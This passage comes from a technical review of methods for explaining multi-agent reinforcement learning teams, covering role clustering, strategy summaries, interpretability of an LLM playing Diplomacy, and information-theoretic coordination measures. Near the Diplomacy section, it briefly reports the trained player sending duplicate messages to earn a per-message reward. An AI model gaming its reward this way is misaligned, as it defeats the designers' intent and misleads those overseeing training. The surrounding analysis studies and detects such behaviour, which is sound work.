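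For hide-and-seek, Omidshafiei and colleagues used four saved versions of the policies, which OpenAI had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They recorded 100 episodes of each, shuffled them, and trained MOHBA without the labels. The resulting clusters matched the labels well. The fort-building cluster was slightly closer to the ramp-defence cluster than the ramp-use cluster was, although ramp use came between the other two in training. The researchers suggest this is because the seekers struggle to find the hiders in both fort building and ramp defence.

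This is encouraging because the environment is complicated and another team had trained the agents. However, the comparison was by eye, and each label belonged to a different saved policy, so any consistent difference between the four policies, such as how fast the agents move, would help to separate them even if it had nothing to do with forts and ramps.

The clusters also depend on which data is used. MOHBA's maps cover many training runs and every stage of training, and in one dataset 93% of the trajectories earned less than half of the best reward, so much of the variety is between good and bad policies. Recordings of one fully trained team would vary much less and might all end up in a single joint cluster. The number of clusters can also depend on how many dimensions the latent variables have. For a simulated cheetah with separate agents for its front and back legs, more dimensions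 tended to produce more clusters.

### Inferring an organisation

*An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to recover goals and duties as well as roles. Its framework, MOISE+MARL, mainly lets designers impose an organisation on agents during training, but it includes a method called TEMM for analysing agents afterwards:

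1. TEMM looks for sequences of observations and actions that several agents' histories share, and groups the histories by them. Each group is an implicit role. If one role's sequence contains another's, TEMM treats the two as a general role and a specialised version of it.
2. It clusters the situations that successful groups pass through. Situations that many successful episodes have in common become implicit goals, and a set of goals that agents achieve together is a *mission*.
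3. It checks which roles go with which missions. If agents in a role pursue only one mission during some period, the mission counts as an obligation. If they sometimes pursue other goals, it counts as a permission.

The distance between the agents' actual behaviour and this inferred organisation gives a score for *organisational fit*. In predator-prey, Overcooked, a warehouse game and a cyber-defence simulation, groups that trained freely scored between 0.43 and 0.50, while groups that had to follow roles during training scored between 0.83 and 0.91.

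This shows that TEMM can detect an organisation when one exists. It is weaker evidence about freely trained groups, which most need explaining. A score of 0.45 could mean that the agents have no stable roles, or that TEMM has missed the roles they do have. The paper warns against assuming that every trained group resembles an organisation. The clustering also needs manual configuration, and the paper recommends examining the results and removing spurious roles and goals by hand. This is sensible, but two analysts could obtain different organisations from the same recordings as a result.

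### Roles that training builds in

In *ROMA* and *R3DM*, by contrast, roles are part of the agents' design. *ROMA* computes a role for each agent from its current observation, as a list of three numbers, and a second network turns these numbers into the weights of that agent's policy. Wang and colleagues train the whole system on

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{TD}+\lambda_I\mathcal{L}_I+\lambda_D\mathcal{L}_D$$

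where $\mathcal{L}_{TD}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss and the $\lambda$s are weights. $\mathcal{L}_I$ favours roles that are recognisable from an agent's past behaviour, which keeps them from changing at every step. $\mathcal{L}_D$ pushes every two agents either to have similar roles or to behave differently.

In one StarCraft battle, the agents controlled a healer, two Marauders and seven Marines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned dissimilarity between agents' trajectories was about 0.96 for units of different types and 0.08 for units of the same type. These types already have different abilities, so the result mostly confirms that the measure works. A battle against exploding enemies gave a more interesting result. One Zealot walked ahead to set off the explosions while the rest of the group, including other Zealots, waited behind, and its role was far from all of theirs.

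Without the two extra losses, *ROMA* never won the battle with the healer. This version also did worse than QMIX, a standard method without roles, on two of the three maps in the comparison. Some of the failure must therefore come from the rest of *ROMA*'s design, so the result doesn't show that winning requires roles.

*R3DM* adds a bonus reward for behaviour in which an agent's role affects what it does and observes next. In one battle, this led one unit to act as a decoy and lure three enemies away while the others split into two sub-teams and attacked the weakened main force. The designers have to set the number of roles in advance. Goel and colleagues tried between two and eight on one map and found no statistically distinguishable difference in final performance, although training was fastest with three. The number of roles in such a group therefore reflects the designers' choice and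 reveals very little about the task.

Built-in roles have an advantage for explanation because the role is an input to the policy, so a researcher can change it and observe what the agent does differently. A role found by clustering is only a label for past behaviour, and the agent's network may contain nothing that corresponds to it. But built-in roles exist because the designers rewarded them, so they can't show whether ordinary training would have produced a division of labour.

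### Measuring how differently agents behave

Sometimes the question is just how varied a group is. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure this by presenting two policies with the same observations and comparing their choices. They compare outputs rather than network weights, because networks with different weights can behave identically. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

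$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|\,n}\sum_{\mathbf{o}\in\mathcal{B}}\sum_{k=1}^{n}W_2\big(\pi_i(o_k),\pi_j(o_k)\big)$$

where $n$ is the number of agents, $\mathcal{B}$ is a set of recorded moments and $o_k$ is what agent $k$ observed at that moment. $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability somebody would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution of actions into the other. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average over all pairs of agents:

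$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j)$$

Unlike the clustering methods above, this requires access to the policies, since recordings don't show what agent $i$ would have done in agent $j$'s place.

Bettini and colleagues tested SND on agents that move to goals on a flat surface. When every agent had its own goal, SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5 as the group grew from two to eight. When half the group had one goal and half had another, SND fell from 1.49 with two agents to 0.81 with eight, because a larger share of pairs behaved the same way. An older measure, Hierarchic Social Entropy, rose in both cases. SND measures how different two typical members are, while Hierarchic Social Entropy is more sensitive to how many kinds of behaviour there are.

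A low SND doesn't rule out roles. In another task, two robots carried a bar with an off-centre weight through a gap. A pair with separate policies and a pair with one shared policy both reached the maximum reward. The shared policy worked out from the bar's motion which end each robot was holding, and acted accordingly. Its SND is zero by definition, because two copies of a policy always respond identically to the same observation, yet the robots still had different parts to play. (The separate policies coped better when Bettini and colleagues added noise to the observations.)

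Designers can also set diversity directly. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) describes policies with a shared part and an individual part. The training program scales the individual part until SND reaches a chosen value. Measuring diversity in such a group would largely recover the value the designers chose, as with the number of roles in *R3DM*.

### Why similar agents need not be a team

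Suppose four agents play a version of Cleanup with two orchards, north and south, each with its own river. Each orchard has one cleaner and one eater. The two cleaners have learned one policy and the two eaters another, and the distance between the two policies is $x$. Each eater's harvest depends on the cleaner of its own river.

| Pair | Difference in behaviour | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| North cleaner and south cleaner | 0 | None |
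| North eater and south eater | 0 | None |
| North cleaner and north eater | $x$ | Strong |
| South cleaner and south eater | $x$ | Strong |
| North cleaner and south eater | $x$ | None |
| South cleaner and north eater | $x$ | None |

Grouping agents by similar behaviour gives the two roles, while grouping them by how they depend on each other gives the two teams, one in each orchard. The two cleaners have the same role but may never meet, and if one stopped working, the other would have no reason to change its behaviour.

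SND can't distinguish the teams either. Four of the six pairs differ by $x$ and two don't differ at all, so the average is $2x/3$. If the two eaters swapped orchards, both teams would have new members, but the behavioural distances, and therefore SND, would stay the same.

The choice of features could hide this problem. If an analyst included each agent's position on the map, the program might well group the agents correctly into north and south, but only because partners are near each other. It would also put an idle agent in the north orchard into the northern group.

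To find the teams, an analyst needs evidence of how agents affect one another. Recordings can provide hints, such as the north eater's harvest rising whenever the north cleaner has been busy. A proper test would be to stop the north cleaner and check which eater's harvest falls.

The real Cleanup group in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* would need such a test too. Its apple counts are enough to identify the roles, but not to tell whether all three cleaners were needed or two could have left without anyone eating less.

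### Giving the roles back to the agents

Researchers can go beyond describing the discovered roles by assigning them to agents and checking whether the agents then behave accordingly. *ExRole* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of three language-model agents that answer questions by searching documents.

They first described each turn in earlier recordings by 30 numbers, such as how often the agent had searched so far and how often it had found useful evidence. An encoder learned to compress these numbers in a way that helps predict the agent's next action, whether it will find evidence later, and the group's final reward. Then k-means grouped the compressed turns. Where the number of clusters was open, the program chose the $k$ that maximised

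$$\text{separation}(k)+0.2\times\text{stability}(k)$$

where stability is the agreement between clusterings that start from different random points. This guards against clusters that appear by luck in a single run. Practical needs still had a say: on one set of questions the researchers fixed $k$ at three because there were three agents, and on the other the program chose four clusters, of which they used three. The role names, such as "Researcher" and "Verifier", came from a fixed list of four.

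Each role then became an instruction for an agent in new episodes. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on the two sets of questions.

| Roles given to the agents | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| From clusters | 31.5 | 49.0 |
| None | 20.0 | 38.0 |
| Written by hand | 13.0 | 31.5 |
| Random | 16.5 | 36.0 |
| From clusters, but shuffled | 8.5 | 42.3 |

On MuSiQue, shuffling the roles was worse than having none, which suggests that the match between agents and roles matters. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, shuffled roles beat having none, so the match accounts for only part of the benefit. The comparison with the role-free group also doesn't isolate the effect of roles, because *ExRole* changes both the agents' training and their instructions.

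Liu and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the effect of an agent's role from the effects of which agent it was and when it spoke. They took trained agents and varied the speaking order and which agent had which role. Agents searched on 97% of their turns as Researchers, 86% as Analysts and 61% as Verifiers. Knowing the role reduced the error in predicting an agent's action by about 19%, even after accounting for the agent's identity and speaking position.

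This is causal evidence, since the experimenters assigned the roles and behaviour changed accordingly. But these agents had trained with role instructions, so it is not very surprising that an agent given a Researcher's instructions searches more. The result doesn't show whether the original groups, whose recordings supplied the clusters, had divided their work this way.

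## Summaries of team strategy and tests of their accuracy and usefulness

Several methods condense many episodes into a readable account of what the team does and in what order, such as "each drone takes the nearest fire, then both go to whichever is still burning". A list of roles leaves out this information.

A summary of a team's strategy should be readable, faithful to what the agents do, and useful to someone with a task to carry out. Each property needs its own test, because a summary can have one without the others. For example, "The drones divide the fires between them" is easy to read, but it is false if both drones always attack the larger fire first. A full log of the drones' positions is faithful, but hardly anyone could follow it. A summary that is both readable and faithful may still not help someone decide whether to send a third drone.

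### Task charts and answers to questions

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, summarised trained teams in search-and-rescue, warehouse and food-gathering tasks. Their method has four steps:

1. An analyst lists true-or-false features that matter in the task, such as "the drone detects the victim".
2. A program runs the trained team many times and records only these features. This merges a huge number of situations into a few *abstract states*. One task with three robots produced 63 of them, with 577 transitions.
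3. The program estimates how likely each transition is by counting, then finds the most probable path from start to finish.
4. It keeps only the moments at which a robot completes a task, and arranges them in a chart.

A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities $T$. Maximising a product is the same as minimising a sum of negative logarithms,

$$\arg\max_\rho\prod_t T_t=\arg\min_\rho\sum_t-\log T_t,$$

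so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find the best path $\rho$. For the three-robot task, the result was this chart:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground robot 1 | – | Remove obstacle | – |
| Ground robot 2 | Rescue victim | Remove obstacle | – |
| Drone | Rescue victim | – | Fight fire |

Two robots with the same task in the same column are cooperating on it. This summary is much easier to read than 577 transitions, but the most probable path may not be typical. For example, a path of seven transitions, each with a probability of 0.8, would describe only about one episode in five.

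The program can use the same abstract states to answer questions such as "When does the drone rescue the victim?" It separates the states in which the drone rescues the victim from the rest, then finds the shortest logical formula that distinguishes the two groups. A direct version of this method gave the answer that the drone rescues the victim when it detects the victim and ground robot 1 does not detect the fire, or does not detect the obstacle. The conditions about the fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the answer omits the ground robot that has to help.

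Boggess and colleagues fixed this by telling the program beforehand which robots and features matter for each task. The answers became shorter and included the cooperation. But the analyst then supplies the requirement that a drone and a ground robot work together, so the program did not derive it from the policy.

### Questions about a sequence of tasks

In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), the same researchers let a user propose a whole plan and ask why the team doesn't follow it. For example, robots I and II remove the obstacle ($\tau_1$), then robot I rescues the victim ($\tau_2$), then robots II and III fight the fire ($\tau_3$). The program turns this into a formula:

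$$P_{>0}\big[\Diamond(\tau_1\wedge\Diamond(\tau_2\wedge\Diamond\tau_3))\big]$$

The symbol $\Diamond$ means "eventually", so the formula is true if the three events have some chance of happening in this order. A model checker, a program that searches every path through the abstract states, checks whether any path satisfies the formula. If none does, the method runs the team ten more times from the states that came closest to the plan, in case the first recordings missed something.

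If the plan still fails, the program finds the first step that goes wrong, works out what was missing, corrects the plan and tries again. In the example, it finds that the robots must fight the fire before they remove the obstacle, and that robot I needs robot III's help with the victim.

The word "must" is stronger than the evidence, which is only that the fire always came first in the recordings. The fire may physically block the way to the obstacle, or the team may have learned a fixed habit. Either would explain why this team doesn't follow the plan, but retraining could remove only the habit.

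A positive answer from the checker can also be wrong, although Boggess and colleagues state that the team could follow any plan it accepts. The abstract states record only which robots have finished which tasks, so the checker may join the start of one episode to the end of another, even if the robots' positions would make that combination impossible.

Both methods assume that somebody can see the whole team. Agents acting on their own observations have no common clock, so it may be unclear which robot finished its task first. Boggess and colleagues (2025) handle this with a *Hasse diagram*, which contains only the orderings that can be established from the recordings. Each task is a point labelled with the agents that completed it, and arrows connect each agent's successive tasks. Suppose robot 1 does A and then C, while robot 2 does B and then helps with C. A and B both come before C, but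 the order of A and B is unknown.

Answers to questions keep this uncertainty by using "must" for tasks that always come before C and "may" for tasks with no established order. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to one "when" question contained 153 possible conditions and no certain ones, which reflects the uncertainty but is hard to read.

For nine robots and seven tasks, each diagram has eight points and covers one episode. A summary that shows every robot's task sequences side by side has 534 points but covers 100 episodes. Those 100 episodes all gave different diagrams, so a reader who wanted to see every diagram would have 800 points to look at.

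### What readers learned from the summaries

All three papers tested the explanations on people, mostly recruited through university mailing lists. Participants answered questions about the robots using either the new explanation or a simpler one, then rated it on seven scales, including satisfaction and trust.

| Explanation | People | Correct answers | Correct with the comparison | Higher ratings (statistically significant) |
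|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task chart (2022) | 116 | 1.8 of 2 | 0.9 of 2 (animation) | 1 scale of 7 |
| Answers to single questions (2022) | 116 | 5.2 of 6 | 2.3 of 6 (unfiltered answers) | 7 of 7 |
| Answers about task sequences (2023) | 88 | 3.1 of 4 | 0.6 of 4 (first failure only) | 4 of 7 |
| Hasse diagram summary (2025) | 20 | 4.25 of 6 | 3.1 of 6 (side-by-side graphs) | 1 of 7 |

The first row is the most informative. People answered twice as many questions correctly with the chart as with the animation but rated the two about equally on six scales, so ratings alone would not have shown most of the chart's advantage. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people liked watching the robots move.

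However, the design of these comparisons favours the new methods. In the 2023 study, the simpler explanation gave only the first reason why a plan would fail, and people needed the second to answer some questions. A person guessing "yes" or "no" would get about two out of four right, so a score of 0.6 out of four suggests that the simpler explanation misled people or left them choosing "not sure". A further study in 2025, with 21 people, had a similar problem because it asked which tasks *could* come next, but the comparison listed only the tasks that were certain to come next.

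Participants were also asked to answer "based on the explanation", so the questions test whether a reader can apply the explanation. Its fidelity has to be established another way. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes people who oversee agents, those whom agents assist, and those who work alongside them. Surveys like these come closest to oversight, but no participant had to supervise a running team.

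### Replaying a summary as a strategy

Having agents follow a summary directly tests whether it contains what matters. Wai, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this in *MEASE* with teams they had trained using QMIX, recording 1,000 episodes of each of four tasks. In the main example, four siege tanks in StarCraft fight an enemy group on the way to a target.

MEASE builds a summary in five steps:

1. **Store the events.** An event is what all the agents did at one time step, together with the time. A memory network merges identical events and stores each episode as a sequence of them, labelled as a win or a loss. To preserve the order, it multiplies the activation of earlier events by $1-\tau$ whenever a new one arrives, where $\tau$ is a decay rate, so older events have lower values.
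2. **Merge similar episodes.** The network compares a new episode $\mathbf{x}$ with a stored one $\mathbf{w}$ by the angle between them, and merges them if $\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}/(\|\mathbf{x}\|\|\mathbf{w}\|)$ is at least 0.25. This is a loose requirement, and the 1,000 tank episodes became 48 stored ones.
3. **Retrieve by time interval.** The program divides the episode into ten equal intervals and averages the events in each, weighting every event by how well its time matches the interval.
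4. **Keep shared actions.** Within each interval $k$, it keeps an action $a$ only if at least two agents take it:

$$s_k=\{(a,c):c=|\{i:a^i_k=a\}|\geq 2\}$$

5. **Merge repeats.** If neighbouring intervals have the same actions, they become one entry.

For the tanks, this gave a short plan in which they move away from the enemy, spread out to the north and south, move away again, advance, and then concentrate their fire on enemies 1, 4, 2 and 3 in that order.

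Wai and colleagues had agents carry out the plan in ten runs of 1,000 episodes. They also tried three altered versions.

| What the tanks followed | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original trained policy | 93.7% |
| MEASE plan | 93.2% |
| Plan with west and north in place of south and north at step 4 | 88.1% |
| Plan with north and west in place of west at step 8 | 69.9% |
| Plan without spreading out | 19.8% |

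The plan clearly contains enough to win this battle, and spreading out is an essential part of it. This is stronger evidence than a reader's opinion, because a vague or badly wrong plan would have lost. (The paper's abstract describes the result as 93% of the original performance, but 93.2 is more than 99% of 93.7.)

Equal win rates don't establish that the plan describes how the original team won. Comparing the plan with the original team's moves in each interval would test that more directly. The altered plans also show only which steps the plan depends on. The trained policy might have recovered from a bad move at step 8, but the plan cannot react.

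The plan fixes what the tanks do at each time, whatever the enemy does, so the replay test is limited to predictable scenarios. Wai and colleagues classify both tank tasks as low in randomness. Their other two tasks, moving through a passage and balancing a ball on a platform, start with objects in random positions, and the paper reports no replay results for them. A fixed sequence of moves would probably do badly there, even if it accurately summarised what the team usually did. Much of what needs explaining in such tasks is how the agents adjust to the situation and to each other.

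The two-agent rule also treats coordination as several agents doing the same thing, but dividing labour often requires them to do different things. In the *ROMA* battle described earlier, one Zealot walked ahead to set off the explosions while the others waited. The rule would keep the waiting and drop that Zealot's moves, although the tactic depends on them. In a task with only two agents, the rule keeps only the moments when both do the same thing.

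The summary also records how many agents took an action but not which ones, so an analyst looking for roles can't use it to tell whether the same tank always goes north. Lowering the threshold to one agent would restore the specialists' actions but make the plan longer and more cluttered.

In the readability test, 31 people watched ten recordings of the tanks, first without an explanation and then with one. They rated the explanations on a five-point scale for clarity, usefulness and satisfaction, and the median scores were between 3.8 and 4.0. Nobody had to predict what the tanks would do next or spot a mistake in an explanation, so the ratings don't measure understanding. One statement they rated was that the explanation "contains accurate information", which they could judge only by comparing the explanation with the video.

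### Finding changes in thousands of Diplomacy games

Action sequences are a poor summary of agents that negotiate in words. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied a large language model, Qwen3-235B, while it learned to play Diplomacy against six other powers. They had 6,400 trajectories from two training runs, and the model improved in only one of them. The main analysis used 900 trajectories from that run, each about 50,000 tokens long.

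Yan and colleagues used two methods to produce hypotheses about how the player's behaviour changed during training. In the first, one language model shortened each trajectory and then summarised each training batch. Another generated 14 hypotheses from the batch summaries, most of them about broad strategy, such as a growing focus on attacking Germany.

The second method used a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a network that converts another network's internal activity $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of features,

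$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),$$

where $W$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are learned and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Almost all the features are zero at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as royal titles. Here $\mathbf{x}$ came from a separate model, Gemma 3, as it processed the game transcripts. The features therefore describe the player's text and not the player's own network, and an analyst could use the method with nothing but the transcripts.

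With about 262,000 possible features, Yan and colleagues needed several steps to get to something readable:

1. They kept only the activity on text that the player itself had written.
2. They calculated how strongly each feature's activity rose or fell over training.
3. A language model described the candidate features and scored how interesting they were, and the researchers dropped those that scored below 3 out of 5.
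4. A language model grouped the remaining features by the behaviour they seemed to represent.

Grouping features matters because a single feature often means little on its own. References to Napoleon, aristocratic titles and talk of empire could each be a quirk of wording, but together they suggest that the player increasingly adopted an imperial persona.

These hypotheses describe one player's language, so more talk about alliances, for example, doesn't show that the player's alliances lasted longer or that its partners relied on them.

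### High ratings and low usefulness

Yan and colleagues first asked three developers of the Diplomacy environment to rate whether each hypothesis was clear enough to apply to new examples and whether it was worth exploring further. The developers did not know where the hypotheses came from.

The second test used language models as judges. Each judge read two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and had to decide which came later. Each judge did the task with and without a hypothesis as a hint. The last column gives the share of hypotheses that improved the judge's accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

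| Source of hypotheses | Experts: worth exploring | Experts: clear | Helped the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 90% (26 of 29) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 45% (9 of 20) |
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 86% | 21% (3 of 14) |

The experts liked the language-model summaries best, but those summaries did worst with the judge. Experts who had built the environment could identify clear and plausible hypotheses, but not the ones that would help someone distinguish early play from late play.

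Some of the gap is due to the short passages. A claim like "The player becomes more willing to take risks" is hard to check in 250 tokens, even if it is true of whole games. The grouped features were mostly about wording, which is visible in a short passage.

The researchers also chose the passages in a way that makes the test easier than it sounds. If a hypothesis stated that a behaviour increases, they picked a late passage where the behaviour was prominent and a random early passage. A judge told to expect more royal titles late in training could choose the passage with royal titles, and would often be right even if titles had not become more common. Yan and colleagues repeated the test with both passages chosen at random. The average improvement stayed at 8.3 percentage points for summaries and fell only from 8.0 to 7.0 for single features. This is reassuring, but they report no such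 figure for the grouped features, which have the most impressive result.

Thirty-two people then did the same task, with 18 of the hypotheses as hints. Without hints, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Seven of the 12 feature-based hypotheses and one of the six from summaries raised their accuracy. The most helpful hint, about the player using possessive language to claim territory, raised it to 100%. The least helpful, about the player struggling less with the game's interface, lowered it to zero.

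There were 277 responses, only about 15 per hypothesis including those without a hint, so the individual scores are unreliable. The overall pattern still suggests that a sensible-looking hypothesis can make people's judgements worse.

### Playing better with the summary

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the hypotheses could improve play. They gave an untrained copy of the model ten behaviours to imitate when playing France, each with three examples from the transcripts. It scored 43.65 on average, 14.2% more than the 38.20 scored by a copy without the advice.

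The statistical evidence for this gain is weaker than it appears. The paper describes ten games with the advice and ten without, and reports a test statistic of 2.91. The stated averages and spreads give that value only if there were 20 games in each condition. With ten games in each, the statistic would be about 2.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of the advice helped. The model received ten descriptions and 30 examples at once, and the experiment didn't include a comparison prompt of similar length containing ordinary Diplomacy tips. One of the ten descriptions, about proposing formal non-aggression pacts, had lowered human accuracy in the early-or-late task. It may still have been good advice despite being a poor guide to when a passage was written, or the other nine descriptions may have produced the gain.

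Some of the features were useful to the people running the training. One tracked whether the player correctly used the command that ends a phase of the game. It separated the successful run from the failed one at batch 6, three batches before their rewards diverged. But one run of each type is too few to estimate how often such a signal would be a false alarm.

Another feature showed that the player was sending duplicate messages. The designers had given a small reward for each message, so duplicates were an easy way to earn more reward. The player had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues confirmed both behaviors with a simple text search, which didn't depend on the autoencoder or on a language model's description of its features.

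## Statistical measures of coordination in the whole group

Statistical measures reduce a group's recorded positions and actions to numbers, which an analyst can compare between groups or with what chance would produce. Calculating them requires no access to the agents' networks and no experiments on the group. But many of these numbers can be high for reasons unrelated to coordination, so the choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of measure.

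### Alignment and dispersion

The simplest measures describe the shape and motion of a swarm. The alignment score $\phi$ introduced earlier was for agents that could face only two ways, but it extends to any number of directions. The analyst represents each agent's heading by an arrow of length 1, averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. *Dispersion* is the agents' average distance from the centre of the group:

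$$D=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}\rVert$$

where $x_i$ is agent $i$'s position and $\bar{x}$ is the average position. A tight flock has high alignment and low dispersion, while a group milling around a point has low values of both.

Hunting teams need slightly different measures, such as where the predators are when they capture prey. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of predators to chase two prey on a small grid, then switched learning off and compared them with predators that moved at random against the same prey. In 20 of 24 combinations of training methods and physical limits on a 5×5 grid, both trained predators were close to the prey at a capture more often than random ones were. But in 21 of the 24, they were on opposite sides of the prey less often than random ones. They mostly arrived from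 the same side, as two predators would if each simply chased the nearest prey.

### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty here means *entropy*, $H$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin flip and 0 for something that never varies. For two agents' actions $X$ and $Y$,

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains about $X$ once $Y$ is known.

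Suppose two agents watch a light that turns red or green with equal probability, and both go left on red and right on green. Each agent's action has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing one action is enough to know the other, so their mutual information is also 1 bit. Yet the agents don't interact, and each would behave the same way if the other were absent.

Atif and colleagues had this problem with real learners. To detect whether the two predators were responding to each other's moves, they measured the mutual information between those moves and subtracted a baseline computed from shuffled data. But they found that the measure rises whenever both predators react to the same situation.

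The way the program broke ties between actions could also raise mutual information. On an 8×8 grid, the predators often had to choose among several untried actions that they valued equally. Some versions of the program chose at random, and others took the first action on the list, a move to the right. Predators with the "first action" rule had higher mutual information in all 12 combinations that the researchers compared, although none of these predators met the study's definition of coordination.

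The measure can also miss coordination. If one firefighting drone always goes left and the other always goes right, neither action varies, so the measure is 0 bits.

Controlling for the situation helps account for common signals, but an analyst can control for too much. Agents with separate policies choose independently once their full histories of observations and actions are fixed, so controlling completely for both histories would always give 0 bits, however well the agents worked together.

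### Transfer entropy

Mutual information is symmetrical, so it can't indicate which agent follows which. *Transfer entropy* adds a direction by using time. It measures how much agent $X$'s past helps to predict agent $Y$'s next action, beyond what $Y$'s own past already provides:

$$T_{X\to Y}=H(Y_t\mid Y_t^-)-H(Y_t\mid Y_t^-,X_t^-)$$

Here $Y_t^-$ and $X_t^-$ are the agents' actions before time $t$.

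Researchers often treat positive transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ as evidence that $X$ influences $Y$, but a common signal can also produce it. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ both copy a signal that is a new random bit at each step, and the signal reaches $X$ one step before it reaches $Y$. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is then 1 bit, even though $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Establishing influence requires changing $X$'s action and observing what $Y$ does.

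Gradual change over time is another source of false results. Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested transfer entropy on pairs of agents that had trained in separate runs and never met, so any influence the test found between them had to be a false positive. The agents played either a public goods game or a congestion game for 12,000 rounds. They explored at random often at first, but rarely by about round 7,800.

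The test used *surrogates*, altered copies of the data that lack the relationship of interest. The researchers shuffled one agent's actions 200 times and recalculated the transfer entropy each time. They flagged a pair if its real transfer entropy was higher than nearly all the shuffled values, which should happen by chance about 5% of the time.

| Method | False positives, public goods game | False positives, congestion game |
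|---|---|---|
| Whole run, ordinary shuffle | 100% | 99.95% |
| Last 4,000 rounds only, ordinary shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Whole run, shuffle within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

With the ordinary shuffle, almost every pair of agents that had never interacted seemed to influence each other. Both agents had become less random during training, so one agent's behaviour indicated how far training had progressed and therefore helped predict the other's behaviour. The ordinary shuffle removes this shared trend because it reorders the whole run. Shuffling only within short blocks keeps the trend, so the real data no longer show more apparent influence than the shuffled data. Even block shuffling gave 9.8% false positives when the public goods game had four learners instead of one.

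Analysts can avoid this problem by recording finished policies with learning switched off, as Atif and colleagues did. But behaviour also changes within an episode. Hide-and-seek agents build first and hide later, so two hiders that ignored each other could still appear linked. Analysts could control for this by pairing a hider from one episode with its teammate from another, which keeps the usual timing but removes any real interaction.

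### Redundancy and synergy

The measures so far compare agents two at a time. Some information about a group exists only in the combination of its members.

Suppose two drones each pick one of two fires at random, and the outcome is a success if both fires are covered. This outcome is the *exclusive-or* of the two choices, meaning that it is a success exactly when they differ. That happens in two of the four equally likely combinations, so the chance of success is one half. Learning which fire either drone picked doesn't change that chance. Each choice alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the outcome, but the two together determine it and carry 1 bit.

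This is *synergy*, information found only in a combination. The agents watching the light show *redundancy*, information that each agent carries separately. Either agent's action reveals the colour of the light, so seeing the second action adds no information.

*Partial information decomposition* divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ carry about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1+\mathrm{Un}_2+\mathrm{Syn}$$

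$\mathrm{Un}_1$ and $\mathrm{Un}_2$ are the information that only one source carries. Each source's own information is its unique part plus the redundancy, so $I(X_1;Y)=\mathrm{Red}+\mathrm{Un}_1$, and likewise for $X_2$. That gives three equations for four unknowns, and somebody has to define one of the unknowns to solve them. A common choice is *minimum mutual information*, which sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. For the two examples, it gives the expected answers:

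| Example | Target | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drones | Success | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Agents copying a light | Colour of the light | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Synergy can arise without coordination between the agents. The drones in this example choose at random and ignore each other, and the synergy comes entirely from the rule that defines success. If they learned to cover both fires every time, the outcome would never vary, so there would be no information about it to decompose.

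### A test for emergence

*Reconciling emergences* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) used this framework to define *causal emergence*. A group-level variable $V$ that can be calculated from the parts, such as the centre of a flock, is emergent if it helps to predict the system's future in a way that no single part does. In recorded data, "causal" means only that one thing helps to predict another.

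Measuring this directly takes a lot of data, so they also give a simpler test:

$$\Psi=I(V_t;V_{t'})-\sum_{j=1}^{n}I(X_t^j;V_{t'})>0$$

Here $X_t^j$ is the state of part $j$ at time $t$, and $t'$ is a later time. The first term measures how much information the group variable gives about its own future. The test subtracts the information each part gives about that future, and a positive result is sufficient for causal emergence.

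In one of their examples, each member of a group is randomly in state 0 or 1, and $V$ is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. At each step the members take new random states, but $V$ stays the same with some fixed probability. If that probability is 0.9, $V$ carries about 0.53 bits of information about its next value. No single member's state carries any information about that value, so $\Psi$ is also about 0.53 bits.

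They also tested a standard simulation of ten flocking birds, which learn nothing and are programmed to fly towards the centre of the flock, align with their neighbours and avoid the nearest bird. With moderate avoidance, $\Psi$ was positive. The test failed with strong avoidance, when the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. It also failed with no avoidance, although the birds circled together in an orderly way.

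### Why large groups can fail the test

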